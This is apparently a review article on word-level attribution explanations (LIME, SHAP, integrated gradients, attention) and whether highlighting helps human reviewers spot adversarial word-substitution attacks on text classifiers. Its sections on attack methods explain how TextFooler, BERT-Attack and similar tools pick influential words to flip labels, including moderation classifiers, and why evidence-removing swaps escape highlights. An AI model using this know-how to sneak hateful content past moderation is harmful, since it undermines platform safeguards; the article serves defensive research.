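# Word-level attribution explanations for reviewing adversarial text attacks

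## Altered texts and word scores

A word-level attribution explanation gives each word of a text a number showing how much it contributed to a computer program's decision about that text. Software usually highlights the words, using darker colour for larger contributions. People first used these displays to understand and debug machine-learning models. Computer security researchers have since proposed using them to help a person judge a text that an attacker may have tampered with.

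Text classifiers are programs that sort texts into categories. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, lists some of their uses, including telling positive film reviews from negative ones, blocking hate speech, and checking whether a bank's chatbot is about to give something that sounds like financial advice. An attacker can sometimes get a text past a classifier by changing a word or two, even though the change makes no difference to a human reader. If other software flags the text as suspicious, a reviewer, who may be a security analyst or a content moderator, has to decide what to do with it. Highlighting the words that drove the classifier's decision could make the review faster and more accurate, and could lead reviewers to trust the system more.

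It is plausible that colouring words by their attribution scores helps people review tampered texts, but there seems to be no controlled experiment comparing reviews with and without the colouring. The existing evidence is indirect, and how far it applies depends on what the attacks change and what the scores measure.

### What a classifier returns

A classifier returns a confidence for each label on a fixed list. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), an early study of attacks on commercial services, describes a sentiment service that returns three numbers, for "positive", "neutral" and "negative", which add up to 1. If a text is a sequence of words $x = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$ and $p_y(x)$ is the confidence in label $y$, the classifier's answer $f(x)$ is the label for which $p_y(x)$ is largest. Many moderation classifiers instead return a single number, say for "hateful", and the operator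 picks the cut-off above which a text counts as hateful.

A classifier's confidence is continuous, but its label doesn't show how confident it was. With two labels, the classifier gives the same answer whether its confidence in the winning label is 0.51 or 0.99. At 0.51, a small drop in confidence is enough to change the label.

Most classifiers in this literature are transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa. A transformer first turns each word, or each fragment of a longer word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, which update each word's representation using those of the other words, and finally computes the confidences. A large language model such as GPT-4o can also classify text if it is instructed to answer with a label.

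### Texts that people and classifiers read differently

A BERT model for restaurant reviews correctly labels "The Fish N Chips are excellent" as positive. Changing "excellent" to "first-class" makes the model label the review negative, even though the sentence is still clearly praise. Sabir, Gao and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Alert-ME*.

The second sentence is an altered text: one that an attacker has changed so that a classifier mislabels it while its meaning for people stays the same. The research literature calls it an adversarial example. "First-class" is the altered word. A word-substitution attack produces altered texts by replacing some words with synonyms, look-alikes or misspellings, and it has to meet two conditions, which Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, write as

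$$f_{\text{model}}(x') \neq f_{\text{model}}(x), \qquad f_{\text{human}}(x') \approx f_{\text{human}}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the altered version, and $f_{\text{human}}$ is the meaning a person takes from the text. An additional constraint is that $x'$ may differ from $x$ in at most $k$ words, where $k$ is small.

Checking the first condition takes two runs of the classifier. The second condition depends on human judgment, which attack software has to approximate. Li and colleagues require a computed similarity between the two texts to stay above a threshold. The MIT group whose work Chandler reports uses a separate language model to check whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

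Replacement words can change a text's meaning. Synonyms are often taken from a space of word vectors, where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Opposites also occur in very similar contexts, so they can be mistaken for synonyms. Li and colleagues warn that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst". Mudryi and Ignatenko found "not good" and "bad" among the fifteen nearest neighbours of the Ukrainian word for "good". When such a swap changes the classifier's label, the new label is correct because the meaning has changed too. Counting these swaps as successful attacks makes classifiers look weaker than they are.

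Owners of classifiers can't test every possible word swap in advance. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) defines a classifier as robust on a text if its label stays the same when any number of the words $w_i$ are replaced with synonyms from the set $\mathcal{S}(w_i)$. If ten words have eight synonyms each, there are $9^{10}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Bouri and colleagues try to prove mathematically that no combination can change the label. The alternative is to try to catch altered texts when they arrive, with the help of a human reviewer.

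A successful alteration may be very small. Most of the altered sentences that the MIT group examined differed from the originals by a single word. In some applications, about 30 words, or 0.1% of a 30,000-word vocabulary, accounted for almost half of all the reversed labels. If single-word changes are also common elsewhere, a reviewer is often looking for one word rather than several.

### Kinds of attack

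Attacks differ in the size of the unit they change. A character-level attack changes letters inside a word, as in the example of "moive" for "movie" from *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025). A person reads past the typo, but the altered string may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. A word-level attack substitutes another real word, so the spelling stays correct and the grammar usually does too. Bouri and colleagues point out that spelling correction can repair some character-level changes, but it won't flag a correctly spelled substitute such as "first-class". Mixed attacks such as TextBugger make both kinds of change.

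Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the whole sentence. They often drift from the original meaning, and they leave no particular altered word to highlight. Highlights should help most against word-level attacks, since careful readers can already spot a misspelling.

Four attacks, all dating from 2018 to 2020, recur throughout the research:

- **TextFooler** replaces influential words with synonyms from a vector space that its makers adjusted to push opposites apart.
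- **BERT-Attack** takes its replacements from a language model that predicts which words would fit the context.
- **PWWS** takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English word meanings.
- **DeepWordBug** makes small spelling changes in influential words.

Each of these attacks first computes word scores to estimate which words most influence the classifier's decision, then changes those words. The altered words therefore tend to be in positions that mattered to the decision, which is the main reason to hope that word scores could help a reviewer.

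These old attacks still fool classifiers tested in 2025 and 2026, though large language models seem to resist them better than small classifiers do. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* that even the least effective attack they tried succeeded about 70% of the time against a September 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation classifier. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports a smaller effect on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. TextFooler changed 15.6% of a small classifier's outputs and DeepWordBug changed 25%, and the resulting texts lowered GPT-4o's performance by about 3% and 10% respectively. Mudryi and Ignatenko measured drops of 6.9 to 15.0 points for GPT-4o on Ukrainian texts altered to fool other models. Updates don't reliably help. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Over Time* that later versions of GPT-4o were no better overall than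 earlier ones at classifying altered inputs.

By contrast, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow report in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* that TextFooler and BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, while TextFooler succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT, cutting its accuracy from an already low 48% to 3%. The RoBERTa result is hard to reconcile with the work of Tuck and Verma, who used attacks including TextFooler and BERT-Attack to collect thousands of altered texts that fooled RoBERTa. It probably reflects the experimental set-up rather than immunity. None of these tests covers the strongest models of 2026, so how those would perform is an open question.

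### How to score a word

A word score, also called a feature attribution, is a number $s_i$ that measures how much word $w_i$ contributed to the classifier's output, normally to its confidence in its predicted label. "Contributed" has no single agreed meaning, so each method below substitutes a quantity that can be calculated. Two methods can therefore rank the words of the same sentence differently without either containing a mistake.

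**Leave-one-out masking** is the simplest. Blank out one word, run the classifier again, and see how far its confidence falls:

$$s_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with $w_i$ blanked out. A large positive score means that the classifier is much less sure of its label without the word, and a negative score means that the word was counting against the label. TextFooler uses this method to choose its targets. Its weakness is that it only ever removes one word at a time. Suppose a review contains both "excellent" and "superb". Blank out either and the other may still hold the confidence up, so both can score close to zero even though the label rests on the pair.

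**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes many words at once. It makes $M$ copies of the text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then looks for a simple additive formula that predicts the resulting confidences from which words are present. Let $z_{m,i}$ be 1 if word $i$ survives in copy $m$ and 0 if not, and let $x_{z_m}$ be that copy. LIME picks the constant $b$ and the coefficients $\beta_i$ that minimise

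$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi(z_m)\Big(p_y(x_{z_m}) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i z_{m,i}\Big)^2.$$

The weight $\pi(z_m)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the formula fits best near the original text. The full method also limits how many words the formula may use. The score $s_i = \beta_i$ is roughly how much confidence the word adds when it is present, across texts similar to this one. The deletions are random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores, and a reviewer who reloads the page could see different words highlighted.

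**Shapley values** come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The words are the team and the confidence is the winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's confidence when only the words in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

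Suppose the words are added to an empty text one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of $w_i$ is the average change in confidence when $w_i$ is added, taken over all possible orders. "Excellent" and "superb" now share the credit, since each comes first in half of the orders. The scores also add up exactly to the difference between the confidence for the full text and the confidence for an empty one. However, the formula runs over every subset of the words. The six-word sentence about fish and chips has 64 subsets, and a thirty-word sentence has more than a billion, so working software estimates the values from a sample.

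Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all need a way to represent a missing word. They may delete it, replace it with a neutral marker, or average over other words that could appear there. The choice affects the scores, and a text with many words removed is unlike most of the classifier's training data.

**Gradients** avoid holes altogether. A gradient is a slope: it gives the rate at which the output changes as one nudges an input number very slightly. Words don't come in slight variations, but embeddings do. Tuck and Verma take the classifier's loss $\ell$, a measure that rises as confidence in the chosen label falls, and compute

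$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}_i} \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j}\, \ell(x) \big\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathcal{S}_i$ now lists the fragments into which the model splits word $i$, and $e_j$ is the embedding of fragment $j$. The score measures how touchy the decision is about that word. Since a length can't be negative, this version doesn't tell whether the word spoke for the label or against it. It also describes the slope at one point only. When the classifier is almost certain, its confidence has levelled off and the slope can be close to zero for every word, including the ones that made it certain.

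**Integrated gradients**, from Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan in 2017, deal with this by adding up slopes along a path. The path starts from a neutral baseline $e'$, for example embeddings made up entirely of zeros, and runs in a straight line to the real embeddings $e$:

$$s_i = \sum_{d} (e_{i,d} - e'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_y\big(e' + t\,(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\, dt,$$

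with $d$ running over the numbers in the word's embedding (for a word in several fragments, one sums over those too). Somewhere along the way the classifier goes from undecided to certain, and the integral picks up which words took it there. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to a known total, here the confidence for the text minus the confidence for the baseline. A different baseline gives different scores, though, and there is no obviously neutral sentence.

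Sabir and colleagues use the term "integrated gradients" more loosely, for an average of the gradients of attention weights across the model, with no baseline or path. Results for this method don't carry over to standard integrated gradients, or vice versa.

**Attention weighted by gradients** exists only for models with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer mixes information between words. In each layer, several parallel units called heads each produce a table $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ says how heavily position $i$ draws on position $j$. It is tempting to use these weights as scores directly, but a word can receive plenty of attention without affecting the label. The remedy is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which keeps weights that are both large and consequential. In the version that Tuck and Verma test, called Grad-SAM,

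$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}_i} \sum_{r} \frac{1}{HL} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(\nabla A_h^{(\ell)} \odot A_h^{(\ell)}\big)_{rj},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $L$ the number of layers, $r$ runs over all positions in the text, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. (In this formula $\ell$ counts layers.) Sabir and colleagues use a close relative that throws away negative contributions, so their scores can show support for a label but not opposition to it.

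Only the methods that need little computation can run while posts are coming in. Sabir and colleagues argue that SHAP and full integrated gradients need too much for real-time use with models like BERT, so they used attention instead. The table lists the number of passes through the classifier. A backward pass is the extra computation that produces gradients.

| Method | Access needed | Passes for a text of $N$ words | A 300-word review |
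|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out masking | Confidences | $N + 1$ | 301 |
| LIME | Confidences | $M$, chosen by the user; longer texts need more for steady scores | Often hundreds or thousands |
| Shapley values, exact | Confidences | $2^N$ | About $2 \times 10^{90}$ |
| SHAP, by sampling | Confidences (some faster variants use the model's internals) | Chosen by the user; longer texts need more | Often hundreds or thousands |
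| Gradients | Model weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | The same |
| Integrated gradients | Model weights | 1 forward and 1 backward per step along the path | Often dozens or hundreds of steps |
| Attention weighted by gradients | Model weights, including the attention tables | 1 forward, 1 backward | The same |

Each pass also takes longer on a longer text. Standard attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length quadruples that part of the computation. Leave-one-out slows down further because it also needs more passes on a longer text.

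Access to the classifier can matter more than speed. A platform that runs its own classifier has the weights and can use any method in the table. A company that rents a classifier over the internet gets confidences at best, so it can't use methods that need gradients from the classifier. It could compute gradients on a substitute model trained to imitate the rented one, an option Tuck and Verma mention, but the word scores would then describe the substitute. If the service returns only a label, even leave-one-out can only show whether removing a word changes that label.

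### Three questions about a flagged text

A highlight shows word scores as colour or shading over the text. A reviewer looking at one may want to know why the classifier chose this label, whether someone has altered the text, or which words they altered.

A word score describes how the classifier relates to its input words, so it can answer the first question directly. How reliable that answer is depends on the score's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the classifier actually used. Faithfulness varies between methods.

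Systems usually rely on a second program, called a detector, to judge whether a text has been altered. A detector can use word scores as part of its input. Tuck and Verma built one that takes the 20 highest-scoring words, masks them one at a time, and measures how far the model's internal representation of the whole text moves. When gradients chose the words, it moved by an average of 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for untouched ones. But masking 20 words at random gave nearly the same ratio, 1.88 compared with 1.93 for gradients, so altered texts look less stable even when the words are chosen without regard to their importance. Choosing words by gradient did improve detection. On news articles with RoBERTa, detection scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.78 with random words and from 0.85 to 0.90 with gradients. Even then, the detector only judges the text as a whole, and the highest-scoring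 word is not necessarily the one somebody changed.

Finding the altered words is a further step, for which Sabir and colleagues' defence, EDIT, trains a separate classifier. The classifier uses attention scores and the drop in confidence when a word is masked, along with how rare the word is in the training data, whether it breaks the grammar, and whether removing it flips the label. Rarity and bad grammar are signs of tampering that don't measure a word's influence on the decision. There would be little reason to add them if a high score were enough to identify an altered word.

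Word scores alone aren't enough to identify altered words, whichever attribution method is used. In an honest one-star review that calls the food "awful", that word will often score high even though nobody has changed it. An altered word can also score low. When an attack replaces "excellent" with "first-class", it both adds a word and removes one. If "first-class" pushes the classifier towards "negative", it should score high for that label, and the highlight will show the reviewer the altered word. But "first-class" may have no effect on the classifier, and the label may have flipped only because the text needed "excellent" to be classified as "positive". The altered word then scores near zero, and the highlights fall on ordinary words elsewhere in the text. A reviewer who has only the altered text can't see that the removal of "excellent" explains the change.

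## Theory and tests of what a word score measures

A toy example shows how an altered word can escape the highlight. A classifier gives every word a fixed weight and labels a text positive if the weights add up to more than zero and negative if they add up to less. "Excellent" has a weight of +2.0, "slow" has −1.5, and the other words in "Excellent chips, slow service" have 0, so the review scores +0.5 and is labeled positive. An attacker replaces "excellent" with "first-class", which was rare in the training data and has a weight of only +0.4. The total drops to −1.1 and the label turns negative.

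In a classifier that only adds up word weights, a word's contribution is its weight. Leave-one-out masking, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all return this weight if they use an empty text as the baseline, so the choice of method doesn't matter here. "Slow" scores −1.5 and is the only word that moves the prediction towards "negative", but the attacker did not change it. "First-class" moves the prediction weakly the other way.

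The label flipped because replacing the word changed the total by the new weight minus the old one, 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6. In general, replacing a word of weight $a$ with one of weight $b$ changes the total by $b - a$, and a highlight can show $b$ but not $a$.

Now suppose the attacker leaves "excellent" unchanged and replaces "chips" with "fries", which has a weight of −2.2 because it appeared mostly in complaints during training. The label flips again, but this time the altered word has the largest score. A reviewer who sees strong colour on a word as neutral as "fries" has good reason to be suspicious.

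| Text | Word scores | Total | Label | Strongest word for that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent chips, slow service | excellent +2.0, slow −1.5 | +0.5 | Positive | excellent |
| First-class chips, slow service | first-class +0.4, slow −1.5 | −1.1 | Negative | slow (untouched) |
| Excellent fries, slow service | excellent +2.0, fries −2.2, slow −1.5 | −1.7 | Negative | fries (altered) |

Highlights are therefore better at showing evidence that an attack added than evidence that it removed. Attacks such as TextFooler work at least partly by removing evidence, since the words they target are mostly evidence for the correct label.

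### Why two methods can disagree

Real classifiers don't just add up word scores, because one word can change the effect of another. Suppose a classifier scores an empty text 0, "not" alone 0, "good" alone +1, and "not good" −1.

Leave-one-out masking removes one word at a time from "not good", which scores −1. Removing "good" raises the score to 0, so "good" gets −1. Removing "not" raises it to +1, so "not" gets −2.

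A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding that word, taken over both possible orders. Adding "good" first raises the score by 1, and adding it second lowers the score from 0 to −1, so its average is 0. Adding "not" first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the score from +1 to −1, so its average is −1.

Both methods score "not" as pushing towards the negative label, but their scores for "good" differ, so one display would colour it as evidence for "negative" and the other would leave it blank. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a word from the actual text. The Shapley value also counts the effect of "good" in an artificial version of the text without "not".

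LIME can match either Shapley values or leave-one-out, depending on how it weights the copies of the text it fits. The four possible copies contain both words, either word alone, or neither. If all four count equally, LIME's coefficients are 0 and −1, the same as the Shapley values. As the weight on the empty copy shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach −1 and −2, the same as leave-one-out. Giving the empty copy little weight is reasonable because it least resembles the original. People who set the weighting probably don't know they are choosing between the two answers.

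Computing gradients requires a classifier that is also defined for partly present words. The function $f(g, n) = g - 2gn$ fits the example, where $g$ and $n$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "good" and "not". At the full text, the slope is −1 for "good" and −2 for "not". Integrated gradients from the empty text gives them scores of 0 and −1.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions, such as how to represent a missing word or which baseline to use. They argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. They want researchers to report the assumptions along with the scores, but coloured words alone don't show a reviewer those assumptions.

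Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much six methods disagree on a classifier that sorts sentences from news articles by topic. They compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words were in both lists at the same rank. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list shifts every word below it. A reviewer glancing at colours cares more about whether the lists contain the same words. Two closely related gradient methods, which were among the better matches, shared 61% of their words, while two random selections would share about 25%.

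Krishna and colleagues also computed rank correlations over all the words, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME's correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and those of a sampling version of SHAP were between 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, so the exact figures may not hold for transformers, although the arithmetic of "not good" applies to both.

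Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 said that they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up survey, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A reviewer whose software shows only one method wouldn't find out about the disagreement.

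### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee

People often prefer SHAP and integrated gradients because their scores add up to a known total. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in PNAS, proved that this tidy property comes at a price. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output for this input minus the average output over a baseline: $\sum_j s_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$. The baseline $\mu$ can be a single neutral input or a whole distribution, such as the training data.
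- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves close to the current input, for example whether the output rises or falls as input $j$ increases, or whether it responds to input $j$ at all. The user has to choose between two candidate behaviours by looking only at the scores.

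The theorem needs two more conditions. Input $j$ must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any of the candidate behaviours near $x$ with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size are. Then every rule for choosing between the two behaviours satisfies

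$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the lowest chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour across all models that have it. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of detecting the second behaviour across all models that have it. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

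The reason is easiest to see in a model with one input, where completeness allows only one score, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X)$. This is the difference between the curve's height at $x$ and its average height, and it gives no information about the slope at $x$. Bending the curve far from $x$ can make the difference any number while leaving the curve near $x$ unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

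A SHAP score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores small changes to that input, and a positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the input would increase the output, although people commonly read highlights in these ways.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still be useful for a particular spam filter if training produces only models on which the scores happen to work. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this possibility. They proved that, for a family of very simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the image datasets.

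None of the experiments used text, and the proof is for continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a sentence can hold thousands of different words, so I expect the result to apply to text, but nobody seems to have measured how severely it affects word scores.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from complete and linear attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. Two complete and linear methods could agree perfectly and both be uninformative.

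All the common attribution methods recover a linear model correctly, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on modified inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided its output can't change too abruptly.

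The direct approach for text would be to try synonyms. If ten words have eight synonyms each, replacing one word at a time takes only 80 extra runs. In the toy example, changing "first-class" to "excellent" turns the label positive, so this check finds the altered word that the highlight missed. But an honest customer could also have written "First-class chips, slow service", and the classifier would return the same scores for the same words, so the check would flag "first-class" there as well.

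### Deletion tests

Since theory offers no guarantee, researchers test the scores on actual classifiers. The difficulty is that nobody has a list of the words a classifier really used. The usual substitute is to delete words and watch the confidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe the two standard measures. Let $T$ be the set of highest-scoring words, $x_{\setminus T}$ the text without them, and $x_T$ the text with everything else removed. Then

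$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus T}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_y(x) - p_y(x_T).$$

If the scores are faithful, deleting the top-scoring words should lower the classifier's confidence a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should lower it very little, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name.

In the altered review, "First-class chips, slow service", deleting "slow" raises the total from −1.1 to +0.4 and turns the label positive, so the highlight on "slow" easily passes the deletion test. The highlight faithfully explains why the classifier chose "negative", but it points the reviewer to a word the attacker didn't change. Good results on deletion tests are therefore evidence about why the classifier chose its label, and only indirectly about what an attacker changed.

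Even as tests of faithfulness, they have a serious weakness, because a text full of gaps is unlike anything in the training data. In an extreme example from Hase and colleagues, BERT is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and an explanation is then tested by replacing the word with a mask token, a neutral placeholder. The classifier never saw a lone mask token in that training, so its answer depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start training. These factors also affect any score computed from that answer.

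The method of removing words also matters. On short film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the same words with the placeholder.

Hase and colleagues also tried random search, a deliberately crude method. They picked sets of words at random, ran the classifier on each, and kept whichever set did best on the test. With both methods limited to about 1,000 passes through the classifier, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because random search uses the test itself to choose the words. But it does show that a method can score well without any insight into how the classifier processes text. On one dataset, random search found sets of words that made the classifier 17 points *more* confident than the complete text did.

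The proposed remedy is to include texts with random gaps in the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the classifiers far steadier on incomplete texts. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, it also lowered the comprehensiveness of the sets found by random search from 56 to 32 points. Apparently, much of a deletion score can come from the gaps being unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

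*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this objection into its definition of faithful scores. The scores must predict how the model's output changes when the input is changed (agreement), and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way (validity). An ordinary classifier trained on complete texts fails the validity condition, even if its scores meet the agreement condition.

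Other researchers have tried to repair the test instead. *Double Trouble* (2021) describes deleting the top words from the training texts, retraining the classifier, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The retrained classifier is used to gaps in the text, but it isn't the classifier that produced the scores. The test also needs a large set of explanations at once, so it can't be used to check the highlight on a single flagged post. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer deletion that makes the inputs less strange by blanking out only part of each word's embedding. How much is blanked out depends on the word's score.

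The results are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that researchers use sufficiency to rank methods against each other, and that what counts as a high or low value remains vague. Even the size of a method's lead depends on the measure and on the order in which words are deleted. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) introduces a scoring method for transformers and reports that, when the most relevant words are deleted first, it beats the next best method by a factor of 1.30 on one measure of lost confidence and 2.25 on another. When the least relevant words are deleted first, the factors are 1.34 and 1.03.

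When the correct word scores are unknown, one way to test attribution methods is to build a task where the right answer is known. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on strings of 20 random tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many strings the top score should fall equally often on every position. Plain gradients strongly preferred certain positions. On a scale where 0 is an even spread and 1 is the greatest possible bias, they scored between 0.39 and 0.53 for BERT, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were near zero for every method, so they didn't reveal that one was much worse than the others. However, both metrics rely on deleting words, which can't change much in a classifier that has learned nothing.

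Kamp and colleagues then tested the methods on real sentences, using classifiers that detected causal statements almost perfectly. For BERT, LIME mostly picked sensible verbs such as "produce" and "increases". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked a mix of such verbs, punctuation, articles and topic words. Texts without a causal statement contained no signal for the methods to identify, so more of the top scores went to punctuation and small grammatical words.

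If that last finding holds for moderation, the highlights on a successfully disguised hateful post will tend to fall on commas and articles. Someone who alters such a post wants the label "not hateful", and a classifier may well give that label because it finds nothing hateful.

### The dispute over attention

The longest argument in this field is about whether attention weights explain predictions. The weights need little extra computation because the model already produces them, and they make attractive pictures. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether they also explain predictions and concluded that they largely don't. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based scores, and a very different set of weights could lead to the same prediction. If a classifier reaches the same answer whether it attends to "awful" or to "the", it is hard to argue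 that attention on "awful" explains the answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the term, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. A model learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Swapping in different weights afterwards shows that other weights are possible, but not that the model would have learned them.

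Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones to see whether attention matters for the task. The second retrains the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The third freezes a set of weights and checks whether they are useful in a simpler model, and the fourth trains a complete model to have misleading attention. Alternative weights sometimes existed, but they performed poorly on the third test. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to mean that the learned weights carry information about the task, and that the earlier results hadn't ruled out attention as an explanation.

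Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. A reviewer will assume that the most attended word decided the label, but Wiegreffe and Pinter show only that attention isn't arbitrary. The low correlation between attention and gradients is weaker evidence than it looks, because established methods also disagree with each other and a mismatch doesn't show which method is wrong.

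According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), researchers resolved the debate over attention by separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and attention pictures can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers then began intervening on attention heads directly to see what changes. Attention in transformers may not even be plausible. Preliminary experiments in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) suggest that no single layer or head in BERT-like models is likely to have attention that makes sense to people.

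The 2019 dispute was about recurrent networks, which came before transformers. Firmawan and Darnoto compared SHAP with attention on transformers in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, published in July 2026. They trained four models on film reviews and on tweets labelled for hate speech, masked the top one, three or five words, and measured the average change in confidence. SHAP did better than attention in all 24 comparisons. The table gives the results for five masked words.

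| Model | Film reviews, SHAP | Film reviews, attention | Hate speech, SHAP | Hate speech, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7% | 28.4% | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa | 47.1% | 31.7% | 37.4% | 23.5% |
| DistilBERT | 38.5% | 26.1% | 30.2% | 19.7% |
| DeBERTa | 49.3% | 33.2% | 39.8% | 25.1% |

The direction of the result is believable, but the test favours SHAP, which computes its scores by masking words. The objection about unfamiliar gaps also applies to masking. The effects are surprisingly large, since masking one token changed confidence by 17% to 23% in film reviews that average 231 tokens. Both methods did worse on hate speech. Firmawan and Darnoto attribute this to slang and implied meaning, which spread the evidence over several words.

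These results are for raw attention from the last layer. They aren't direct evidence against scores that weight attention by gradients, such as Grad-SAM and the scores in Sabir and colleagues' defence, but they don't show that the weighting helps either.

### How stable the scores are

A highlight is hard to trust if correcting a typo moves it to another word. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the top-scoring word changes after small random edits. They computed leave-one-out scores for six models on film reviews and news, then altered the text in several ways: swapping or deleting letters, deleting or shuffling words, replacing words with synonyms, and translating the text into German and back. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top word changed.

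| Model | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 8B | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 70B | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The small classifiers kept the same label in more than 99% of cases, but their top word changed almost half the time. Zhang and colleagues at the business software company Workday say that auditors objected to such explanations in practice because fixing a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. Switching methods may not help, since in a smaller comparison on BERT the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out.

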